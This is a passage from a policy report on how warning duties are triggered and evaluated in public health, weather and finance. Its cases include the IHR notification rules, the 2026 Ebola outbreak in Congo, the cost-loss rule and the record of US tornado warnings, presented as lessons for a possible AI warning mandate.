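The treaty partly makes up for this by letting WHO use other sources. Under Article 9, WHO may use unofficial reports, such as a newspaper story or a message from an aid group. Before acting on one, it must consult the state concerned and try to get the report verified. The state has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever information it has, although a bare acknowledgement counts as a first reply. Informants get little protection, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified".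 States must also tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, about evidence of dangers abroad that comes from infected travellers or goods entering their territory. A neighbour may therefore report what the affected state has not.

Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023), many of whom work at WHO, describe in *Global public health intelligence* how the organisation collects and checks evidence. Staff use software to scan online news, social media and official websites around the clock, and partner organisations email reports. Analysts compare each possible signal with other reports and with past patterns in the area. They then discard it, watch it for up to a week or two, or ask for verification. WHO's offices in 147 countries, territories and areas can make their own enquiries while WHO waits for a government's answer.

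States often miss the 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's verification requests. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, cites WHO's report to its member states, which shows that WHO sent 255 requests in 2025 and states answered 61% of them in time. Ramakrishnan, who writes for the Third World Network, a campaigning group, complains that the report doesn't explain what happened to the other 100 or so. WHO assessed 472 events that year and substantiated 396, so most of the events it looked into were real. The response rate is a useful warning to anyone drafting a reporting duty for AI developers, because states missed a binding deadline about two times in five even when an agency that already suspected something asked them directly.

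### Ebola in 2026: an alert before the notification

The Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared in May 2026 became the deadliest in the country's history. WHO (2026) says it received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-east, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May. The provincial laboratory ran a standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative. On 15 May the national laboratory found Ebola in eight samples, and sequencing identified the rarer Bundibugyo virus. The government declared the outbreak that day, when there were already 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

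The Director-General declared an international emergency on 16 May, after consulting Congo and Uganda, which had confirmed an imported case. WHO was still following up with both states on the official IHR notification. The state's duty to notify, the treaty's firmest obligation, therefore seems to have done little to speed up the alarm. The alert of 5 May had already started the investigation, and the Director-General could act on what WHO knew.

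Most of the delay came before WHO heard anything. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April, three weeks before the laboratory confirmed the virus. The outbreak probably began much earlier. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, cites a Red Cross document that describes widespread fear in Mongbwalu since 30 March after a series of deaths. Nobody can now confirm that those people died of Ebola. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) judged it plausible that the virus had passed from an animal to a human in the second half of February. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa said genome sequencing also pointed to February.

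If February is right, the virus spread for about three months before the declaration, and only ten days of that fell between WHO's alert and the laboratory result. The regional director said health workers had mistaken early infections for more common diseases, particularly malaria. A shorter deadline for notifying WHO would not have helped, because the people who saw the first patients didn't know they had anything to report. But residents of Mongbwalu were reporting suspicious deaths by the end of April, according to allAfrica. A channel that accepted reports of unexplained deaths, without waiting for a diagnosis, might have saved some weeks.

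Earlier Ebola outbreaks involved similar delays. *The geography of waiting* reports that Uganda confirmed its 2022 outbreak about six weeks after the earliest symptoms investigators later traced. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. In West Africa, the first patient is thought to have died on 28 December 2013, and WHO was notified almost three months later, on 23 March 2014.

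### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

Ebola outbreaks attract attention partly because they go badly, so their delays may be longer than usual. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) made the broadest measurement in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*. For 347 outbreaks in WHO's public bulletins, they reconstructed the dates of the first symptoms or medical visit, the discovery and the first public report. The median outbreak was discovered after 20 days and publicly reported after 32. The medians were 27 and 43 days in Africa, and 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific. The sample leaves out any outbreak that WHO never wrote up, so the true delays may well be longer.

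The revised IHR took effect in June 2007, so the study also allows a rough test of whether a legal duty to notify speeds up the discovery and communication of outbreaks. It is the closest thing here to a measurement of such a duty's effect. Kluberg and colleagues found that an undiscovered outbreak was about 84% more likely to come to light on any given day after the revision took effect. But the improvement was largest when they divided the data at 2005, two years before the rules applied, which suggests that something else, such as the SARS epidemic of 2003 or the spread of the internet, was already speeding up discovery. The time to public communication did not change significantly after 2007. The study therefore shows no clear effect of the duty, but it doesn't prove that the duty failed, because the number of outbreaks was small and the treaty obliges states to tell WHO rather than the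 public.

Unofficial sources may report outbreaks somewhat sooner than governments do. For outbreaks between 1996 and 2009, the median time from the start of the outbreak to the first public report was 23 days when that report came from a nongovernmental source and 33 days when it came from a government, though the difference could be due to chance.

Two newer studies report much shorter delays, but they measure between different start and end points. For *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to review 41 events from 2018 to 2022. Of these events, 54% were detected within seven days, and 71% were reported to a public health authority within a day of detection. The longest delay before detection was 157 days. The governments chose the events,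 partly based on which had good records, so these percentages do not describe outbreaks in general. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not know about or suspect the disease, as in Congo.

Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, surveyed African health ministries on 83 outbreaks in 2024. The median time to detection was four days, but the study counts an outbreak as detected when the first patient arrives at a health facility, whether or not anybody there recognises the disease. An Ebola outbreak would therefore count as detected even if the clinic treated the first patient for malaria. The study defines notification as a report within the country, not to WHO.

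| Study | Events | What the researchers measured | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kluberg and colleagues | 347 outbreaks worldwide, 1996–2014 | Start to discovery | 20 days |
| Kluberg and colleagues | The same outbreaks | Start to first public report | 32 days |
| Bochner and colleagues | 41 chosen events in five countries, 2018–22 | Emergence to first record in any system | 6 days |
| Bochner and colleagues | The same events | Detection to report to a health authority | Under 1 day |
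| Moussana and colleagues | 83 outbreaks in Africa, 2024 | Start to first patient at a health facility | 4 days |
| Moussana and colleagues | The same outbreaks | Arrival at the facility to national report | Under 1 day |

In both recent studies, people took longer to recognise a problem than to report it, which they usually did within a day of recognising it. There are exceptions, such as polio, for which Moussana and colleagues found a median of 12 days to notification. Still, a legislature that shortens the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 targets the step that is usually quicker.

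### Demanding data

Financial bodies can request data instead of waiting for a report. Article 15 of the ESRB Regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, requires European and national authorities to give the board all the information it needs for its tasks, but the board must follow a set order. It must first check existing statistics. It may then ask the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, normally for totals that do not identify individual firms. If they cannot supply the data in time, the board may ask central banks, national supervisors and statistics offices, and then the member state itself.

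To request data about a single firm, the board must also explain in writing why the firm matters to the whole system and why the board needs the data, and it must consult the relevant European authority. If that authority thinks the request is unjustified or disproportionate, it sends the request back and asks for further reasons. Once the board has given those reasons, whoever holds the data must hand it over, provided they have legal access to it.

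Article 15 does not let the board demand data directly from a bank or fund, so the board can obtain only what another authority already holds or may lawfully collect. This spares firms from answering the same question twice, but it seriously limits a body whose task includes finding dangers that other supervisors have overlooked. The EU legislature seems aware of some of these difficulties, since it requires the board to report by November 2027 on the legal obstacles that prevent it from exchanging information with other authorities.

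The US Office of Financial Research can demand data directly from financial companies. Its director may issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable order, after finding in writing that the office needs the data for its work and has coordinated with the company's regulator. If the company refuses, the office can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

Neither law requires a published count of these demands, so it is hard to tell how often either body has used its powers. The American office used a regulation, not a subpoena, for its best-known recent data collection, which covers a large market where firms lend each other cash overnight against securities, privately and without a clearing house. It ran a pilot with nine dealers in 2022, adopted a rule in May 2024 and received the first regular reports that December. The power to issue subpoenas may still have helped, since firms are more likely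 to cooperate with an office that could compel them. But the process took more than two years, and it began only because officials already suspected they were missing something in that market.

### What the cuts of 2025 and 2026 did to the data

In March 2025 the National Weather Service suspended balloon launches at Omaha and Rapid City and cut six other sites from two launches a day to one, because the new administration's dismissals and early retirements had left it short of staff. The cuts eliminated about 70 launches a week, roughly 5% of the national total. Meteorologists predicted worse forecasts, especially for storms in the middle of the country. That prediction is much harder to check than the documented loss of data, because satellites and aircraft supply some of the same information and the weather is easier to forecast in some years than in others.

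In July 2025 the CDC cut the number of germs that states in its FoodNet programme must track from eight to two, salmonella and a dangerous group of *E. coli*. Tracking the other six, including listeria, became optional. Other national systems cover some of those six, and states can choose to keep tracking them, so listeria outbreaks may not take longer to find now. Researchers would have to compare detection times before and after the change to find out.

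WHO, which faced the withdrawal of the United States, its largest donor, lost 23% of its emergency workforce, according to an oversight committee quoted by Ramakrishnan. These staff scan for signals and press governments for answers, among other duties. It is unknown whether they now do this more slowly, and the 61% response rate for 2025 is not enough to tell without a comparable figure for earlier years. In the outbreaks that Moussana and colleagues studied, confirming polio took a median of 47 days. They suggest that reduced funding may have worsened the delays, but they did not test this, and the outbreaks date from 2024, before the American cuts.

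In finance, the clearest case from 2025 is a budget bill passed by the House that would have removed most of the funding of the Office of Financial Research, although large banks pay for the office through a levy. The Senate dropped the provision. Had it become law, firms might still have had to report their data with hardly anyone left to read it. That problem would have been harder to notice than a missing weather balloon, which leaves a gap any forecaster can see, because the financial records would have looked complete even if nobody had analysed them.

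### What each route depends on

Observation requires knowing what to measure and funding instruments and staff through years when little happens. Notification requires an informant who recognises the event and has less to fear from reporting it than from keeping quiet. Better training helps informants recognise events, but getting them to report despite their fear takes confidentiality, legal protection or a penalty for silence. An agency that demands data must already suspect enough to ask for the right data, and somebody it can legally compel must have recorded them.

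## Setting the trigger: thresholds, questionnaires and judgement

Agencies use broadly four methods to decide whether evidence justifies a warning. Some compare a measurement with a fixed number, and some consider both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Others answer a set list of questions, or start from a published indicator and then apply their own judgement. The choice of method largely determines how much discretion officials have in carrying out a duty to warn.

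### A fixed number: wind and hail

The American severe thunderstorm warning has a very simple trigger. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023), an internal directive, a local forecast office "should" warn when radar, satellite images or reliable reports indicate gusts of at least 58 miles per hour or hail at least one inch across. A warning normally lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the forecaster issues a new one if the storm is still severe then. The rule also covers storms with little or no lightning, so a forecaster can't withhold a warning because a squall doesn't look much like a thunderstorm.

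A sample sentence in the directive describes tennis-ball-sized hail three miles northeast of Emporia at 4.55 pm. The directive counts tennis balls as 2.5 inches, so a warning is clearly due. The warning would be labelled "considerable", which starts at 1.75 inches of hail or winds of 70 miles per hour. The top label, "destructive", starts at 2.75 inches or 80 miles per hour, so this storm would fall a quarter of an inch short unless the wind was that strong. This matters because, according to the National Weather Service's *Thunderstorm Damage Threat Categories* (2021), only "destructive" storms set off emergency alerts on mobile phones. Any fixed threshold produces awkward cases near the line, but a forecaster can settle them in seconds.

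Section 313, the statute on storm warnings, contains none of these figures. They come from an agency directive, which uses the word "should". A forecaster who ignored a storm with two-inch hail would depart from the agency's instructions but probably not break a law.

Because the numbers are in a directive, the agency can change them without going to Congress, and it has done so. An older Weather Service description, *Severe Thunderstorm Warning (SVR)*, gives the hail threshold as three-quarters of an inch, with the same wind speed as today. The agency raised the hail threshold to one inch in the directive's 2010 edition, *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification*. doc.surf's *Severe thunderstorm warning*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so not the best authority, attributes the change to public complacency caused by frequent warnings and to studies that found little damage from hail smaller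 than an inch. The agency introduced the "considerable" and "destructive" labels in 2021 and wrote them into the directive in January 2023.

This flexibility lets forecasters correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong, but it also lets an agency reduce its own obligations. After 2010, three-quarter-inch hail no longer counted as severe, so an office that didn't warn of it hadn't missed anything. The agency seems to have had good reasons for that change, but a body under pressure from industry could raise a threshold for worse ones. Japan's rule for emergency warnings requires its weather agency to consult governors and publish its criteria, which makes it harder to make such a change unnoticed.

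A fixed threshold is also based on the strength of the hazard rather than the harm it may cause. A 58-mile-per-hour gust triggers the same warning over an empty wheat field as over a crowded fairground.

### Likelihood and impact: Britain's grid and Japan's levels

Britain's Met Office bases its weather warnings on expected harm. Its forecasters place each event on a grid of likelihood against impact, and the position determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. Yellow can mean that minor disruption is likely, or that severe disruption is possible but not very likely. Red requires both severe impact and high likelihood. The Met Office issued red wind warnings for Northern Ireland and parts of Scotland for Storm Éowyn in January 2025. The same wind speed can lead to different colours in different places, since gusts that cause little disruption in Shetland could bring down trees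 and stop trains around London.

The grid lets an agency warn early about something terrible that probably won't happen, whereas a forecaster with a rule like the American one has to wait until the evidence indicates a storm over the threshold. But the Met Office's forecasters have to estimate both likelihood and impact, and an outsider can't easily show that either estimate was wrong. If they judge severe flooding unlikely and a town floods, they may have made a mistake or an unlikely thing may have happened, and only a long run of warnings can distinguish the two.

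Japan has used rarity as a substitute for impact. When the Japan Meteorological Agency introduced emergency warnings in 2013, it reserved them for conditions expected only once in several decades. The idea is that people build drains, river banks and houses to cope with the weather they usually get, so weather that is very rare in a place is likely to do great damage there. Forecasters can calculate rarity from past records, so it is less open to dispute than an estimate of damage. But this method requires decades of records and becomes less reliable if the climate is changing.

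In late May 2026 Japan reorganised its warnings around what residents should do. The Japan Meteorological Agency had issued six kinds of emergency warning, seven kinds of warning, 16 kinds of advisory and five kinds of early notice, according to its outline of the reform, *防災気象情報の改善について* (2025). Weathernews' *What Will Change Under the Revised Weather Service Act?* (2026) describes the old system as so complicated that people struggled to tell which alert mattered to them. River flooding, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges now share a single five-level scale. River flooding previously had an ordinary warning but no emergency warning.

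The main addition is a "danger warning" at Level 4. Jiji Press' *Japan to Switch to Revamped Weather Warning System* (2026) explains that this warning prompts municipalities to instruct residents to evacuate. An emergency warning now corresponds to Level 5 and means a disaster may already have occurred, so municipalities order people to protect themselves wherever they are. The Level 4 warning is therefore the most useful, and a law that attached its strongest duties only to the highest level would bring them into force when it might be too late to leave.

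### A questionnaire: four questions about an outbreak

Weather agencies know in advance roughly what they are looking for. The IHR are meant to cover even diseases that nobody has seen before, so they can't list a threshold for each one. Instead, the state must answer four questions in Annex 2 about any event. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the state must notify WHO.

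States must report a few diseases without going through the questions. In 2009, a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or human infection with a new subtype of influenza was enough to require notification. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* still refers to four diseases that states must notify in all circumstances, but the requirement for polio has since become broader, according to WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). That change required a treaty amendment, whereas changing the American hail threshold required only a new edition of a directive.

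Ebola is on the annex's list of diseases that must always go through the four questions, not the list that requires automatic notification. The questionnaire doesn't require a diagnosis. In the Congolese outbreak of 2026, the alert of 5 May described an unknown illness that had killed four health workers. An official with only those facts could have answered yes on seriousness and unusualness, and those two answers make an event notifiable. The national laboratory identified the virus ten days later.

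The other two answers soon became clear. WHO pointed out that the affected province is a commercial hub bordering Uganda and South Sudan, and Uganda then confirmed two imported cases, on 15 and 16 May. As for restrictions, WHO urged countries on 17 May not to close their borders or limit travel and trade, which suggests that some were likely to do so. By then all four answers were yes, although two would have been enough.

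### How consistently officials answer

The Ebola case is easy because the early facts were so alarming. To find out how officials handle less obvious events, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the national offices that deal with WHO to assess ten fictitious events (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). Offices in 142 states replied, 74% of those asked. Seven international experts assessed the same events, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five experts agreed on it.

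The offices were good at recognising events that needed reporting. For the five events that the experts considered notifiable, a median of 82% of offices agreed. For the four that the experts considered not notifiable, the median was only 51%, about what random guessing would produce. The experts couldn't agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

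Most of the disagreement came from the wording of the questions. The offices agreed that arsenic in drinking water was serious, and that a SARS-like illness that killed health workers was both serious and unusual. They disagreed on whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, and Haustein and colleagues concluded that only a numerical threshold would produce full agreement on that. In another scenario, bacteria resistant to every available antibiotic appeared in one area. Most offices considered this serious, so the decision depended on whether it was "unusual or unexpected". Either answer is defensible, because doctors have for years expected resistance to spread, but a case this extreme was still rare.

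The offices also broke the rule for combining the answers. Of the 142, 64% did so at least once, for instance by finding that an event met two criteria and then deciding not to notify. This happened in 15% of all assessments. One of the ten events was a case of wild-type polio, which states had to notify automatically. At least 9% of offices did not call it notifiable, since no event got more than 91% agreement.

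Following the rule strictly would have made the results worse. If every office had notified whenever it answered yes to two questions, the offices would have reported more events that the experts thought harmless, without catching significantly more of the important ones. Some officials seem to have noticed that the rule was leading them to an unreasonable decision and set it aside. The experts never broke the rule, but they had answered yes less often. This suggests that better definitions and examples would help more than stricter enforcement of the two-yes rule.

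The questionnaire changed some decisions. On average, respondents thought notification was right in 62% of cases when giving their personal opinion and in 66% when applying the treaty. The difference is small but in the direction the drafters wanted.

Offices in richer countries and offices that used the questionnaire more often matched the experts somewhat better, but these two factors together explained only 15% of the variation in how well offices matched them.

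The survey probably overstates how well the system works, because respondents were anonymous and answering yes could not harm their country's tourism. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that, in practice, these offices were "not yet a major source of early information". The questionnaire is unlikely to be the main reason, since the same offices recognised most of the serious events in the survey. Late recognition and fear of the consequences, both described above, are more plausible explanations.

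### From notification to a global alarm

A state must notify WHO if it answers yes to two of the questions, but WHO applies a separate and more demanding test before raising the alarm. The annex to the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an "extraordinary event" that endangers public health in other states because disease could spread across borders, and that could "potentially require a coordinated international response". The treaty doesn't define "extraordinary". In the same resolution, the Assembly asked the Director-General to develop an approach to risk assessment for these decisions, so governments knew that the definition alone would not settle them.

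WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which announced the emergency, addresses each part of the definition in turn. The Director-General considered the event extraordinary partly because much about it was unknown. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, and the two patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus. The cases in Uganda showed that the disease had already spread internationally, and the response needed coordination across borders. A fixed threshold for confirmed cases would not have triggered the declaration, because laboratories had confirmed only ten.

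The Director-General's discretion also saved time. According to WHO, the Emergency Committee first met on 19 May, two days after the alarm became public.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an event must already be a PHEIC, must involve a communicable disease, and must meet all of the following conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
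- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and whole societies.

The Director-General decided in May, and again on 24 August, that the Ebola outbreak did not meet this definition, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths by 6 October. An outbreak can therefore kill thousands of people without qualifying, because it must meet every condition and one of them is geographical. The cases were in seven of the country's 26 provinces, mostly in the east, and in late May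 WHO had rated the risk as very high nationally but low globally.

That is probably why the Director-General ruled out a pandemic emergency, but the May statement gives reasons only for each part of the PHEIC finding, not for rejecting the higher level. An inquiry into a late warning would most need the reasons for a decision not to go further, so a drafter could require the agency to explain those decisions as well as its decisions to act.

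### An indicator that officials may overrule

Financial authorities face a danger that builds up over years, with no obvious moment to warn. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, uses a formula but lets officials disagree with the result. The formula guides the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must build up when lending in a country grows too fast. The buffer is a requirement rather than a warning, but officials must still first decide whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to act on.

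The calculation in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) has three steps. The authority first divides all credit to households and non-financial businesses by GDP and expresses the result as a percentage. It then works out the long-term trend of that ratio with a standard statistical filter, using only data available at the time. The ratio minus the trend is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points. Finally, the authority converts the gap into a suggested buffer, as a share of banks' risk-weighted assets (their loans and other assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily):

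- If the gap is 2 or less, the suggested buffer is zero.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the suggested buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.
- If the gap is 10 or more, the suggested buffer is 2.5%.

Suppose credit in a country equals 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 percentage points, halfway between 2 and 10, so the suggested buffer is 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets there would need another €2.5 billion of capital. The sliding scale avoids the cliff in the hail rule, since a small change in the gap changes the buffer only slightly.

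The Committee chose this indicator after comparing it with others, including GDP growth, property and share prices, bank profits and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay). The credit gap gave the best signals before past crises. But if GDP falls, the gap widens even if nobody has borrowed more. The thresholds are also set in percentage points of GDP, so they are looser for countries with little debt. A gap of 2 means that credit is 4% above trend where the trend is 50% of GDP, but only 1% above where the trend is 200%. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit but defends it as a robust single indicator.

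For these reasons the formula isn't binding. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current guidelines, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the gap "does not need to play a dominant role" in the decision. Authorities may use other data and set a higher or lower buffer. They can also keep a buffer in place in ordinary times, so some banks may face one when the gap is zero. But authorities should publish the gap regularly and explain what information they used. If the formula gives 1.25% and the authority chooses zero, anyone can see the difference and ask why.

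The guidelines suggest deciding on the buffer every quarter, because the data arrive quarterly. Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead so that banks have time to raise the capital, but reductions take effect immediately. Officials have to rely more on judgement when they release the buffer than when they raise it, because credit can keep growing for a while after a crisis has begun.

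The ESRB has no such starting point when its board votes on whether a risk is "significant". The board publishes a dashboard of risk indicators, but no reading obliges the members to warn, or to explain why they haven't. This lets the ESRB warn about dangers that no existing statistic captures. But when the board doesn't warn, outsiders have no figure they can use to challenge it, whereas a national authority that ignores a credit gap of 6 has to do so in public.

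### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Speed | Room for discretion | Openness to manipulation | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number (US thunderstorm warning) | Minutes | Little once the number is set | Low for weather; the agency can move the number | Easy, with radar records and hail reports |
| Likelihood and impact (Met Office grid) | Hours to days ahead | Considerable, in both estimates | Moderate; an official can shade either estimate | Hard for one warning, possible for many |
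| Questionnaire (IHR, Annex 2) | As soon as somebody answers it | Considerable, in words such as "serious" | High if the state fears the consequences | Fairly easy if the state keeps its answers |
| Indicator with judgement (credit gap) | Months | Wide, but visible | Low to moderate; lenders can move business outside the data | Easy for the formula, harder for the judgement |
| Board vote (ESRB) | As soon as the board can meet | Very wide | Moderate; members may face pressure | Hard while the proceedings are confidential |

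The fixed number looks best on most of these points, but much of its advantage comes from being used for weather, which doesn't react to a threshold. Companies and governments can avoid a warning by staying just below a precise threshold. The Basel Committee anticipated this and chose a measure of credit that includes lending by funds and other non-banks, and bonds whoever holds them, so lenders can't shrink the gap by moving loans out of the banks. The broad measure also predicted banking trouble considerably better than a narrow one. A drafter who wants to use a number for a danger that people control should ask how those people could evade the threshold, and measure that as well.

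Questionnaires have a different weakness, because the person answering may have an interest in the result. The clearest example is the Annex 2 question about travel and trade restrictions. A government that fears a travel ban has good reason to answer no, even though its fear is evidence that the answer is yes. Asking four questions limits the damage, because if one is answered dishonestly, the other three could still produce the two yeses.

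All of these triggers require judgement. With a fixed number, officials exercise it when they choose the number, usually in a quiet year with time to consult. With a grid or a vote, they exercise it as the danger approaches, while people who would lose from a warning are lobbying them. Settling as much as possible beforehand is therefore better if the main concern is pressure on officials. But a rule written in advance can cover only the dangers its drafters imagined, so it is better to leave more open if the main concern is a danger nobody has thought of.

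The IHR achieve some of both by using different triggers for different steps. Countries must always report diseases on a short list. The four questions cover everything else and tend to produce too many reports. An agency can tolerate a trigger that goes off easily if it only prompts a closer look, and at this stage only WHO has to deal with the reports. The general alarm, which can lead to closed borders and lost crop sales, requires the Director-General's judgement.

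## Weighing missed events against false alarms

Wherever an agency sets its trigger for warnings, it will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss events. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so the agency has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed event. Meteorologists and economists use a short calculation called the cost-loss rule to decide this.

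### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose an event has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution would prevent that loss but costs C whether or not the event happens. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

If precautions cost 1 (C) and a flood without them costs 20 (L), the agency should warn whenever the probability of a flood is above 5%. Over 100 days, each with a 10% chance of a flood, a town that always takes precautions pays 100. A town that never does loses about 200 from about ten floods. Warning on all 100 days therefore saves about 100, even though about 90 of the warnings are false alarms. Someone who looked only at the list of warnings would think the agency was usually wrong.

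If the forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the false alarm ratio is one minus the average probability at which the agency warned, so an agency that warns at an average probability of 30% will have a ratio of 0.70. A high ratio can mean that the forecasters are poor, or that they are good and the agency warns at low probabilities because the event would be very harmful.

In the rule, L covers only the loss that the precaution can prevent, so for a tornado it includes harm to people who could reach a basement but not damage to their houses. C and L also vary among those warned. C is far higher for a hospital that has to move its patients than for a family that goes downstairs, so a single public threshold can't suit both. If the agency publishes the probability along with the warning, each can apply its own ratio of C to L. The rule also minimises only the average total loss. Stephenson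 (2025) derives the variance too, which matters to anyone who couldn't survive one very bad year.

The rule is least helpful for catastrophes. If L is large enough, C/L is close to zero, and almost any conceivable danger seems to justify a warning. The decision to warn then depends on whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in ten million, and forecasters can't check such estimates without a very long record. Anyone drafting an AI warning mandate faces this problem immediately, because the possible losses are large and the record is short.

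If the same share of people ignore every warning, the threshold doesn't change, because those people neither pay for the precaution nor benefit from it. The threshold rises if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Let k be the harm from the trust lost with each false alarm. The agency should then warn when p is greater than (C + k)/(L + k). With k equal to 1, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

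But a missed event can also reduce trust. If m is that loss of trust, the threshold becomes (C + k)/(L + m + k). With m equal to 20, that is 2/41, just under 5% again. Whether concern about trust justifies fewer warnings therefore depends on how much trust each kind of error destroys, which researchers can try to measure.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 harmful events occur in a year. An agency warns in time of 60 of them (hits) and misses 40. It also issues 140 warnings that no event follows (false alarms). Its probability of detection is 60/100, or 0.60. Its false alarm ratio is 140 out of 200 warnings, or 0.70. Both figures leave out the many days when the agency correctly issued no warning, because counting them would make almost any agency look excellent.

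The agency can change both figures by moving its threshold, without forecasting any better. The table below shows invented but plausible results for the same agency, with the total cost of precautions and missed events if C is 1.

| Threshold | Hits | Missed events | False alarms | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Total cost if L = 20 | Total cost if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
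| Never warn | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | None | 2,000 | 500 |
| High | 45 | 55 | 55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1,200 | 375 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 140 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Low | 75 | 25 | 325 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 900 | 525 |
| Very low | 85 | 15 | 765 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1,150 | 925 |

If the loss from a missed event is 20, the low threshold is best, even though four in five of its warnings are false alarms. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 200 warnings and 15 hits, so 7.5% of the extra warnings are correct, which is above the 5% the rule requires. Moving to the very low threshold adds another 450 warnings but only ten hits, or about 2%, which is below 5%. If the loss from a missed event is only 5, the high threshold is best, and the low one is worse than never warning.

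Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm ratio is enough on its own to judge an agency's performance. A legislature that set a target only for the false alarm ratio would encourage the agency to stay silent, while a target only for detection would encourage it to warn constantly. Only better instruments or better science can improve both at once. When the National Weather Service missed its 2005 target for false alarms on tornadoes, it explained that, with the technology it had then, better detection brought more false alarms. It added that emergency managers and the media had called a higher false alarm ratio "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and more accuracy.

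### American tornado warnings since 1986

The United States has one of the longest records of missed events and false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 31 years of it and counts a tornado as detected only if the warning came before the tornado began. By that measure, forecasters detected 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. Much of the improvement came in the 1990s, when the Weather Service installed a national network of Doppler radars, which improved detection without increasing false alarms.

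Detection then fell to 53% in 2013 and 50% in 2016. Among tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance, the average lead time dropped from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–16. The strength and duration of tornadoes hardly changed between the years just before 2012 and the years after, so they can't explain much of the decline.

The most likely explanation is that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, Weather Service investigators found that many residents had not sheltered at the first warning, partly because they were used to hearing sirens. Brooks and Correia see signs of a new emphasis on avoiding false alarms from 2012. More tornadoes also got their first warning only after touching down, as one would expect if forecasters were waiting for firmer evidence. In *Independent Evaluation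 of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025), written for the Commerce Department's inspector general, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues found the same decline. They considered this explanation plausible but could not establish the cause.

The Weather Service has goals for all three measures. Bewley and colleagues found that in the twelve years after 2011 it met its false-alarm goal nine times and never met the other two. The 2003 and 2005 results below are from the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006). The 2024 figures are from the agency's email to its congressional affairs staff, *Severe Weather Stats for 2024 (thus far)* (2024).

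| Period | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2003 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 13 minutes |
| Fiscal year 2005 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 13 minutes |
| Goal in 2024 | At least 0.72 | At most 0.71 | At least 13 minutes |
| 1–10 June 2024, preliminary | 0.53 | 0.80 | 8.4 minutes |

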